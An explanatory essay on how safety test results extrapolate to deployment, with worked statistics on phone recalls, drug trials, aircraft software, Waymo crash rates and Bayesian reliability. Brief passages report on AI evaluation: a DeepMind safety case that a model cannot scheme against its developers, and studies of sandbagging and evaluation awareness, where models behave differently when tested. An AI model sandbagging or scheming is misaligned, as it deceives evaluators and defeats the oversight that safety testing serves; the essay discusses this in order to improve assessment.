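# Extrapolating safety from testing to deployment

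## What a safety test is evidence for

Safety testing means running a product under controlled conditions, before the public relies on it, to find out whether it does harm and how often. Carmakers, drug companies, chemical manufacturers, software developers and the companies that build AI systems all do it. No one can test every unit of a product in every situation it will meet, so these industries have to extrapolate from what happened in tests to what will happen in deployment, which means real use by the people and in the conditions the product's makers intended. Products in all of these fields have passed their tests and then done harm, so an assessor has to check the reasoning as well as the test result.

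### The result and the claim

A test shows how one item behaved under the conditions of the test. Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, must state on every report that the results apply only to the items tested. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting*, guidance from the association of European accreditation bodies, deals with a laboratory that left this statement out because its report already gave the product's serial number. Under the guidance, the serial number was not enough, and the customer could not waive the statement in writing, because a reader might otherwise take one result as approval of a whole batch.

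Laboratories face commercial pressure to extend test results to products they haven't tested. *The Pressures of Similarity* (2026), by the American accreditation body A2LA, describes customers asking laboratories to add model numbers to a finished report, sometimes years later, arguing that the hardware is identical and only the label or firmware differs. The customers may well be right, but whether a result carries over to an untested product depends on that product's design, components and operating conditions. A2LA holds that the manufacturer or a certification body should make this judgement.

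Engineers call the written-out form of such a judgement a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues require the argument to explain how the evidence supports the overall claim, and they want a separate argument for having confidence in it. By that standard, passed tests are evidence for a safety case but don't make one on their own. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry that the British standards body links to trials of automated vehicles, uses "acceptably safe" instead of the ministry's "safe", which is sensible because no system is free of risk. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as risk below the level that society tolerates in a particular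 context, and adds that a safety case holds only in environments similar to those the designers considered.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats an AI evaluation as an inference from test performance to behaviour in conditions that the test did not include. That inference can go well beyond what was tested. For example, Google DeepMind wrote a safety case to show that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the tests recorded behaviour in specific tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. In the reviewers' view, tests of behaviour alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision to deploy.

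### The basic terms

The Samsung Galaxy Note7, a phone that went on sale in the US in August 2016, illustrates four terms an assessor needs. A failure is the event the assessor counts, here a battery overheating. Exposure is the amount of use over which the assessor counts failures, here about one million phones over at most six or seven weeks before the recall of September 15. Samsung had by then received 92 reports of overheating, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016). The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, which these reports put at an estimated 92 per million phones, or about one in 11,000, over those weeks. Severity is how much harm a failure does. Of the 92 reports, 26 involved burns and 55 involved property damage, including fires in cars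 and a garage.

These counts are uncertain. The commission later widened the recall to replacement phones, and its *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* gave 96 reports in all, 23 of them new. That leaves 73 for the period in which the first notice counted 92 reports, and the number of burns fell from 26 to 13. Some owners may also never have reported a fault.

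A test can easily miss failures this rare. If Samsung had given 1,000 phones to ordinary users for the same few weeks, the expected number of failures would have been 0.09, and the chance of seeing none about 91 percent. The Associated Press (2017) reported in *Samsung: Note 7 battery design, manufacturing caused fires* that 700 researchers and engineers tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries after the fires to reproduce the fault. Ordinary use of 200,000 phones would have produced about 18 failures.

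Anyone reporting a failure rate has to choose a unit of exposure, and the unit should match the cause of the failure. Drug trials usually count patients, road tests count miles, and chemical plants count batches or hours. For commercial jets, the National Academies give a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so someone who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. If a fault comes from ageing, a rate per product sold will look reassuring while the products are new.

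Risk combines the failure rate with severity. Nuclear meltdowns are rare and catastrophic, while car crashes are common and usually moderate, so an assessor needs to know both rate and severity to compare their risks.

### From test to use in four fields

Carmakers run prototypes on closed proving grounds and crash them in laboratories before they take a new model onto public roads. In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, doesn't approve cars but has run compliance tests since 1968. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle. Euro NCAP, an independent body that rates car safety, then tests some models. Its *Car safety testing* describes a similar progression, from crash tests in a laboratory to track tests of systems such as automatic braking, and then to an assessment of driver monitoring on the road.

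A new drug is tested in animals, then in volunteers, then in patients. *Step 3: Clinical Research*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives typical numbers for the human trials. Phase 1 tests the drug in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients for up to two years, and Phase 3 in 300 to 3,000 for one to four years. About 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of the remainder pass Phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials pass all three. Most of the safety data come from Phase 3, but a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has roughly a three in four chance of not appearing at all among 3,000 people. This is one reason the agency has a Phase 4, with several thousand patients, after approval. The animal stage is shrinking.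 The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that the agency has dropped six-month primate studies it considered unnecessary for monoclonal antibodies, a large class of protein drugs.

In scale-up, chemists develop a process in a flask, engineers repeat it in a larger pilot plant, and the company then builds the full-size plant. This differs from the car and drug paths because the full-size reactor does not exist until the company has committed to building it, whereas a Phase 3 patient takes the same pill that later patients will take.

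Software developers run a test suite, a collection of automatic checks, then release the program to a small group of users, and then to everyone. In a staged release, the group grows step by step, and developers can stop at each step. The V-model, the older method for safety-critical software, puts most of the effort before deployment because errors cost far more to fix when they surface late. Newer methods treat deployment as part of a continuing cycle of development. AI companies have largely adopted the software industry's process and added safety evaluations at the start. In a typical evaluation, as Kaur describes it, testers assemble prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, score the answers, and compare the score with those of earlier versions or with a threshold.

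### A car and a satellite

How well a test result applies to deployment depends heavily on how closely the test can copy deployment, and a crash-tested car closely matches the cars customers buy. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires test cars to be "exactly the same as those vehicles offered for sale to consumers". Euro NCAP selects the cars at random, records their software version, and allows no prototype parts. If inspectors find a component labelled "prototype", Euro NCAP repeats the test and withholds the rating until it has the new result. It also applies stricter selection to the manufacturer's next two models, for instance by taking cars from dealers' stock at least a month after the first customers have received theirs.

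Even crash tests require some extrapolation. Euro NCAP tests one variant of each model, normally the best-selling one, and lets the rating apply to others. It acknowledges that variants may protect their occupants differently, but it won't test another variant just because that one might be the worst case. Still, a buyer of the tested variant gets a car nearly identical to the one that was crashed.

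Satellites are much harder to test under realistic conditions. At an altitude of 250 to 300 kilometres, the air is so thin that a spacecraft loses heat mainly by radiation, whereas on the ground the air carries heat away. According to Physics World, engineers test spacecraft in thermal vacuum chambers because of this difference and because servicing anything in orbit is expensive. A chamber can reproduce the vacuum and the temperatures, but it cannot remove gravity, and the satellite inside has not aged for years in orbit.

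Both gaps have practical consequences. *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, a NASA paper by Gill, Gurecki and colleagues on preparing for the Artemis Moon missions, notes that engineers cannot simply dock two complete vehicles on Earth. They test the docking mechanisms in a vertical rig to reduce the effect of gravity, and rely partly on computer models. Full-length life tests take so long that programmes tend to shorten them or replace them with analysis. The large rotating joints for the International Space Station's solar panels were meant to last 30 years, but the programme had neither the time nor the money for a life test. In late 2007 NASA had to shut down the bearings because they had become so hard to turn. Astronauts replaced the worn parts and added grease, but few satellites can be repaired this way.

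NASA's engineers still see value in ground tests. Gill and colleagues propose that for every test someone should log each difference from the flight, score it, work out what it could do to the crew or the mission, and report the remaining risk to the programme's managers. They want this done early, because managers often accept such differences at the end of a programme, when little time or money remains to remove them.

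### The questions in order

An assessor in any field can use seven questions to look for the same gaps. The early questions mostly call for counting and for comparing records, while the later ones mostly call for understanding how the product fails. A "no" is seldom decisive, but it shows where the safety case needs another argument.

1. Is there enough exposure? The tests must be large enough that the failure in question would probably have turned up. By Kaur's calculation, an AI model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts has supplied good evidence on whether its harm rate is one in 100 or half that: the result shifts the odds by a factor of about 14. On whether the rate is one in 1,000 or half that, the same clean result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3.

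2. Is it the same product? Samsung's first remedy for the Note7 was a phone with a different battery, and some of the replacements overheated too. A repair can also make a new product. Before the shuttle flight STS-93, engineers plugged two damaged oxygen lines in an engine with pins and, treating this as routine, did not fire the engine again on the ground. A pin shot out during the flight and damaged the nozzle. Of 19 pins that had come out in ground tests, 18 did so in the first firing, so one more test would probably have caught it. With an AI model, the product includes the tools and the accumulated context that it has in deployment, and DeepMind's reviewers found these boundaries unclear.

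3. Are the conditions the same? An assessor needs an operational profile, a list of the situations the product meets in use with the frequency of each. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the coldest launch had been at 53°F. That morning the two boosters measured 25°F and 8°F. For a chatbot nobody can write the full list, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that regulators instead demand stated limits (on tasks, populations, languages, tools and model versions) together with evidence that connects the tests to those limits.

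4. Is the scaling law known? A difference in size, dose or speed does little damage to the argument if a reliable rule converts one into the other. A vessel ten times as wide, with the same shape, holds a thousand times the volume but has only a hundred times the wall through which to lose heat. Engineers can allow for that. The trouble comes from effects for which they have no such rule, or do not know that they need one.

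5. Do mild failures share causes with severe ones? Severe failures are usually too rare to count, so assessors count mild ones in their place. An overheated Note7 that hurt nobody was good evidence about burns, because the same fault led to both. A surrogate measure, meaning a quicker or more frequent outcome that stands in for the harm of interest, deserves trust only if it predicts that harm among the people who will use the product.

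6. Does the product react to being tested? A steel beam does not. AI models can: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, threatens every earlier answer, because more tests of the same kind only collect more of the same test behaviour. The checklist in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore asks whether researchers tested or controlled for it wherever it could affect the results.

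7. Can someone see a failure and stop it in time? An assessor can accept weaker test evidence for a product whose early failures are visible, limited and reversible. Samsung could tell owners to switch their phones off, though only after people had suffered burns. A drug whose harm appears years after the first dose gives its maker no comparable warning, and for some products the first serious failure leaves no second attempt.

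## How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Before counting miles or patients, an assessor needs a claim that a test could refute. The claim must specify the harm, how often it may happen, over how much use, and how sure the assessor has to be. For example, "The drug is safe" could become "At 95 percent confidence, fewer than one patient in 1,000 will suffer liver failure in the first year of treatment." Most decisions also need a comparison, usually with whatever people use now.

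A failure-free record can look stronger than it is when it isn't compared with a known failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) discusses a new medical agent that had caused no reactions in its first 167 patients, while the older agent caused about 15 per 10,000. At the older agent's rate, 167 patients would have had 0.25 reactions on average, with a 78 percent chance of none. The clean record is therefore little evidence that the new agent is safer.

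### The rule of three

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives a rule for trials in which no patient is harmed. If none of n patients suffers the harm, the assessor can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is at most 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no harm therefore gives a bound of one in 1,000.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) derives the 3/n rule. If each patient has a chance p of suffering the harm, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1−p)^n. The upper limit on p is the highest value that would still produce no harm 5 percent of the time, so (1−p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 20 patients the rule gives 15 percent and the exact answer is 14 percent, so it works even for small groups.

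The 95 percent means that assessors who always use this method will set a bound that is too low at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular drug meets the bound, which also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 is replaced with 4.6, and for 50 percent, with 0.7. The same 3,000 patients would then support a claim of one in 650 at 99 percent confidence or one in 4,300 at 50 percent, so a rate means little without a confidence level.

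A failure during the test raises the bound, but the test is still useful. The numerator rises from 3 to 4.7 after one failure and to 6.3 after two. An assessor who explains a failure away and restarts the count from zero will get a bound that looks better but no longer holds at its stated confidence level.

Eypasch, a surgeon, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The bound ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series. He thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on one such series. The same arithmetic applies to AI evaluations. In Kaur's example, a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, so the bound is about one in 170. That would still allow thousands of harmful answers a day if the public sent the model millions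 of prompts.

The derivation assumes that every trial has the same risk, that trials are independent, and that someone notices each event. If 300 patients take ten doses each, the study includes 3,000 doses but only 300 chances to find a harm that depends on a patient's genes.

Assessors also make mistakes when they combine bounds. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism in each bound compounds. Suppose that 3,000 patients suffer none of ten different harms. The bound for each harm is one in 1,000, so adding all ten gives one in 100. But because no patient suffered any of the harms, the rule can be applied to all ten together, which still gives one in 1,000.

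### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the US killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

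The requirement grows if the assessor wants to know the rate itself. The statistical uncertainty in a count of x deaths is roughly the square root of x, so an estimate within 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At 1.09 per 100 million miles, those would take 8.8 billion miles and the same fleet about 400 years. Showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers takes longer still, if the test is to detect that improvement four times out of five. Kalra and Paddock's figures for more frequent outcomes are far lower:

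| What the miles have to show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

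A company planning such a test should expect to need more than the minimum of 275 million miles, because even a car safer than human drivers can easily fail. A car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car with a tenth of the rate would have a 74 percent chance.

The figure of 11 billion miles, however, assumes a small improvement. If a car cut deaths by 80 percent, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, and for deaths that is still true. They also noted that the human death rate changes over time. In 1994 it was higher, at 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, mostly because cars were worse. If a company takes decades to beat one year's rate, human drivers may also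 have beaten it by then.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. One copy of the program would have to run for about 1.1 million years before testers could expect to see a failure, and even 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years.

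Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could shorten testing by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued exactly, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take 340,000 years. They allowed an exception for systems that receive only one input a day in service. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test takes about 16 months. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to aircraft.

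Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by calculating the chance that a program will keep working. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the assessor began with no idea of its failure rate. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has even odds of running for another 1,000. It has a 99 percent chance of running for another ten hours, which may be acceptable for an office program but would be far too low for an airliner.

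An assessor needs to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to give a program even odds of running another billion hours without failure, unless the assessor has strong evidence from other sources. A target this high can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that if one critical system fails catastrophically once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from that system alone.

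Testing and fixing bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often are found and removed first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system whose average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and only running the system longer can build confidence that they haven't.

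In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM found that about a third of the faults in his data on large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, according to Littlewood and Strigini. A tester who runs one machine for a year has about a one in 5,000 chance of meeting any particular such fault. With a million machines in use, customers would meet it about 200 times a year, so the company would receive a steady flow of complaints even if the tester were right that the program almost never fails.

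Engineers have drawn different lessons from these limits. Ladkin (2005) thought engineers should stop claiming extremely low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Ashmore also argued that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

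Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that they had never proposed the fixed numerical limit on testing that readers attributed to them. What testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They gave the example of a proposed British nuclear reactor, whose protection system was to fail at most once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take three billion failure-free demands. A thousand computers, each simulating one demand a second, could run them in 35 days. The main doubt would then be whether the simulated demands were realistic and whether the checking program could recognise a wrong answer. If the program missed a whole class of wrong answers, the three billion failure-free results would provide no evidence about that class.

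### Waymo's serious injuries

Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper when Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on surface streets with no human driver, nearly the distance in the RAND calculation.

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Since the first figure has only one significant digit, it could mean two, three or four events. Waymo also reports that its rate is 94.82 percent below the human benchmark, a difference of 55 events. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 events that human drivers would have had over the same distance, which leaves three for Waymo. The city figures also add up to three, with one event in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

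Three is a small number, so the assessor needs an interval around it. Statisticians use the Poisson distribution for counts of rare, independent events. If the true average for this distance were 0.62 events, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or more, and if it were 8.77, there would be the same chance of seeing three or fewer. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 events, or 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. Even the upper end is 85 percent below the benchmark. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes on these streets, provided the benchmark is sound.

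There have been more crashes since June. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes one in July. Waymo says another car struck a pedestrian, swerved across the road and hit a Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that in November a car travelling at speed hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one, and one person went to hospital with life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a crash as an event, regardless of fault, so these two crashes could add three events. Six events over the old mileage would put the upper limit at 0.048 per million miles, still less than a quarter of the benchmark.

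The results for individual cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city. At the human rate, there would have been about ten over the 67 million miles it drove in Los Angeles, but only about two over its 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. For Atlanta, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22.

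### Deaths

A lower rate of serious injury does not by itself show a lower rate of death. Waymo counts deaths among its three serious events but publishes no separate rate for them, and it acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

At least one fatal crash has involved a driverless Waymo. According to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla hit several stopped vehicles at about 95 miles per hour in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, killing a 27-year-old man. One of those vehicles was an empty Waymo at a red light. So Waymo's total to June 2026 appears to include between one and three fatal crashes, not counting any serious crash for which it had not yet obtained the police report.

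*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's true average were also six, the chance of seeing one or fewer would be 1.7 percent, two or fewer 6 percent, and three or fewer 15 percent. Waymo's record would therefore pass the usual 95 percent test only if it had no fatal crash other than the one in San Francisco.

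Even then the result would depend on the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles implies about three deaths over the same distance, so seeing only one would not be surprising. Their figure is lower partly because it counts people killed, whereas Teoh and colleagues count vehicles. If a collision between two cars kills one person, it adds one to the first total and two to the second. An assessor can say that Waymo's fatal-crash rate is probably no higher than about 2.9 per 100 million miles, the upper bound if all three serious events were fatal. The small number of serious injuries makes it plausible that the cars reduce deaths, but the death count doesn't yet establish it.

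### What counts as a crash, and which humans to compare

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers on crashes of all severities that people would normally report to the police. From July 2021 to December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75 percent.

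That result depends heavily on the words "normally report". Throughout this period, federal rules required companies to report any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and they frequently fail to report even those. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have called the police. Driverless Waymos were in 372 of the incidents they kept. Counting all 372 would have given 7.4 incidents per million miles, 83 percent above the human rate. The researchers counted 64 and were confident about only 25 of those. Counting just the 25 would put Waymo 88 percent below the human rate.

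In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but this figure came from two crashes in slightly more than half a million miles. A Poisson interval around two crashes runs from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the result is compatible with cars that are much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own comparison, had 84 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

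San Francisco shows more clearly how the choice of benchmark affects the result. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo raises the police figures to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. The two comparisons also cover different areas and years. Both corrections are reasonable, but an assessor who sees a 90 percent reduction in one report and 76 percent in another should check the human figures before concluding that the cars have improved.

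The average human driver is also a lenient standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) makes this point while calling the cars safer on a limited scale. Waymo would like to compare itself with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that used recent car models as a second benchmark. Waymo's injury claims were 92 percent lower than those for all cars and 90 percent lower than those for recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

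Driverless cars have another advantage in injury statistics, because they often travel empty. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened with nobody inside the Waymo car. Empty cars reduce injuries regardless of how well they drive. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem, since the bags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. By Waymo's count, its cars had crashes in which an airbag deployed 82 percent less often than human drivers did.

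Fault matters too if the claim is about driving skill. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and its title suggests a similar pattern. But if we leave out crashes caused by other drivers, we may miss that a car brakes in ways they don't expect. The IIHS figures offer some reassurance, since other drivers rear-ended Waymos about 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. However, that estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its interval just includes no difference.

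An average over all streets can also hide a weakness in one situation. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school. One such crash barely changes the overall rate. Testing the claim that Waymos are safe near schools requires knowing how many miles they drive there when children are around, which Waymo does not publish. Crash rates also exclude harms such as blocked roads, which stalled Waymos caused during a blackout in San Francisco.

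### The federal crash reports

Outside researchers could make these comparisons more easily if the federal data included mileage. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, mainly so that it can find defects and order recalls, but it does not require them to report how far the vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The other companies in the IIHS study release little or no mileage data, so the researchers counted ten police-reportable crashes for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate.

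Teoh and colleagues also had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, because companies file updates and several companies may report the same crash. They then excluded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash by their definition. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the descriptions, and all of some. The injury categories don't match those police use, and the records don't separate remote driving from remote advice.

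An amendment in June 2025 raised the reporting thresholds closer to those for human drivers, which should remove many trivial incidents. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to go further and mark one main record for each crash, use the same injury scale as the police, and require mileage reports broken down by month, place and type of supervision. They think their own method of reading every description will become unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

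## Carrying evidence over to a new version or a new place

Before a self-driving car's first trip, the company has simulated it, reviewed its design, and often added a simple backup system that can stop it. The RAND mileage figures don't take any of this into account. Strigini (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that nobody would develop a vehicle without such precautions. It is therefore more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. The same question comes up whenever a company changes a product or moves it somewhere new, because the old record is still relevant but is no longer a direct test.

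### Bayes' rule and the least favourable prior

A prior is the set of probabilities an assessor gives to possible failure rates before seeing the test results. To combine the prior with the results using Bayes' rule, the assessor multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a product fails with probability 0.0001 or 0.001 per trial, and the assessor gives the lower figure an 80 percent chance, or odds of 4 to 1. The product then passes 1,000 trials. The chance of that is 90 percent if the lower figure is correct and 37 percent if the higher one is, so the result is about 2.5 times more likely under the lower figure. The odds in favor of the lower figure therefore rise to 9.8 to 1, or a 91 percent chance.

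A complete prior would have to cover every value a failure probability could take. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of such a distribution. Assessors often use a mathematically convenient curve instead. When the tests show few or no failures, the choice of curve can largely determine the result.

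Conservative Bayesian inference avoids that choice. The assessor states only beliefs that he or she can defend, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0001." Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the tests. If the target is 0.001 and the product has passed every trial, this prior puts the whole 80 percent at exactly 0.0001, because that is the value in the stated range at which a product is least likely to pass every trial. It puts the other 20 percent just above 0.001, where a product that misses the target is most likely to pass. This is in effect the two-value example above, so 91 percent is the lowest confidence consistent with the stated belief.

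Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove the general result. With prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, a target p above ε, and n trials without a failure, the confidence in the target is at least

θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−p)^n]

For ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence (θ) | Confidence after 1,000 passes | Passes needed for 95 percent |
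|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 21 percent | 5,700 |
| 50 percent | 71 percent | 3,300 |
| 80 percent | 91 percent | 1,700 |
| 90 percent | 96 percent | 830 |

The rule of three would require 3,000 passes, so a strong prior greatly reduces the testing needed, while a weak one increases it. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a car must drive 69 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the car is 100 times safer than they are. An assessor who starts out only 10 percent confident needs 476 million miles, compared with RAND's figure of 275 million.

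### What the prior cannot support

The prior also limits what testing can show. In this example, no number of passes supports a target below 0.0001, because the assessor never ruled out that the good products are all at exactly 0.0001. Targets slightly above that figure require many passes. For a target of 0.0002, an assessor with 80 percent prior confidence needs about 15,600 passes to reach 95 percent confidence, a little more than the rule of three requires.

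A single failure does even more damage, reducing the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior treats the good products as perfect and a perfect product cannot fail. To avoid this, the assessor also has to defend a belief about the lowest failure rate the technology could achieve. For cars, Zhao and colleagues use one death in a million billion miles, to allow for events such as a tyre bursting on a motorway.

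Informal caution can also be less cautious than it looks. During the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, experts could not agree that the software of the main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recall that, at one stage, people reasoned that because they were fairly confident of that figure, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat it as certain. They point out that if an expert is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below one in 100,000, the remaining 1 percent could still belong to a system that fails every time. The chance that the next demand fails could then be as high as 1 percent, ten times the one in 1,000 claimed. A few tests would rule out a system that bad. At Sizewell, regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly because they could rely more on a simpler hardware backup, and extensive testing later supported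 the figure.

### When one pass makes the next more likely

The formula assumes that trials are independent. Software often violates this assumption, because a fault may affect a whole group of similar inputs, and one failure can corrupt the program's memory and cause another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate what happens if the assessor merely suspects that trials are dependent. Their model uses the probability x that a trial fails and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. If the two are equal, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in clusters and so do passes. In the extreme case, λ = 1, the product either passes or fails every test. A product that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then pass any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

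Even a small suspicion that test results are correlated can greatly reduce the confidence they support. Suppose the assessor in the worked example allows a 5 percent chance that the trials are positively correlated. In Salako and Zhao's model, the guaranteed confidence after 1,000 passes is then 87 percent, compared with 91 percent without that suspicion. It peaks at 91 percent after about 3,300 passes, then falls to 85 percent at 10,000 and 10 percent at 50,000. Even a good product that fails once in 10,000 trials should have failed about five times in 50,000, so a record with no failures becomes better evidence that something is making all the tests come out the same way than that the product is reliable.

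*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists several reasons why software might pass its tests without being reliable. The inputs may happen to be easy, the procedure that generates the tests may never produce the inputs that cause failures, or the pass/fail check may not recognise a wrong answer. More trials of the same kind cannot rule these out, but other evidence can. For example, engineers can plant a known fault and see whether the check catches it. A few real failures during testing also help, because they show that the tests can produce and detect a failure.

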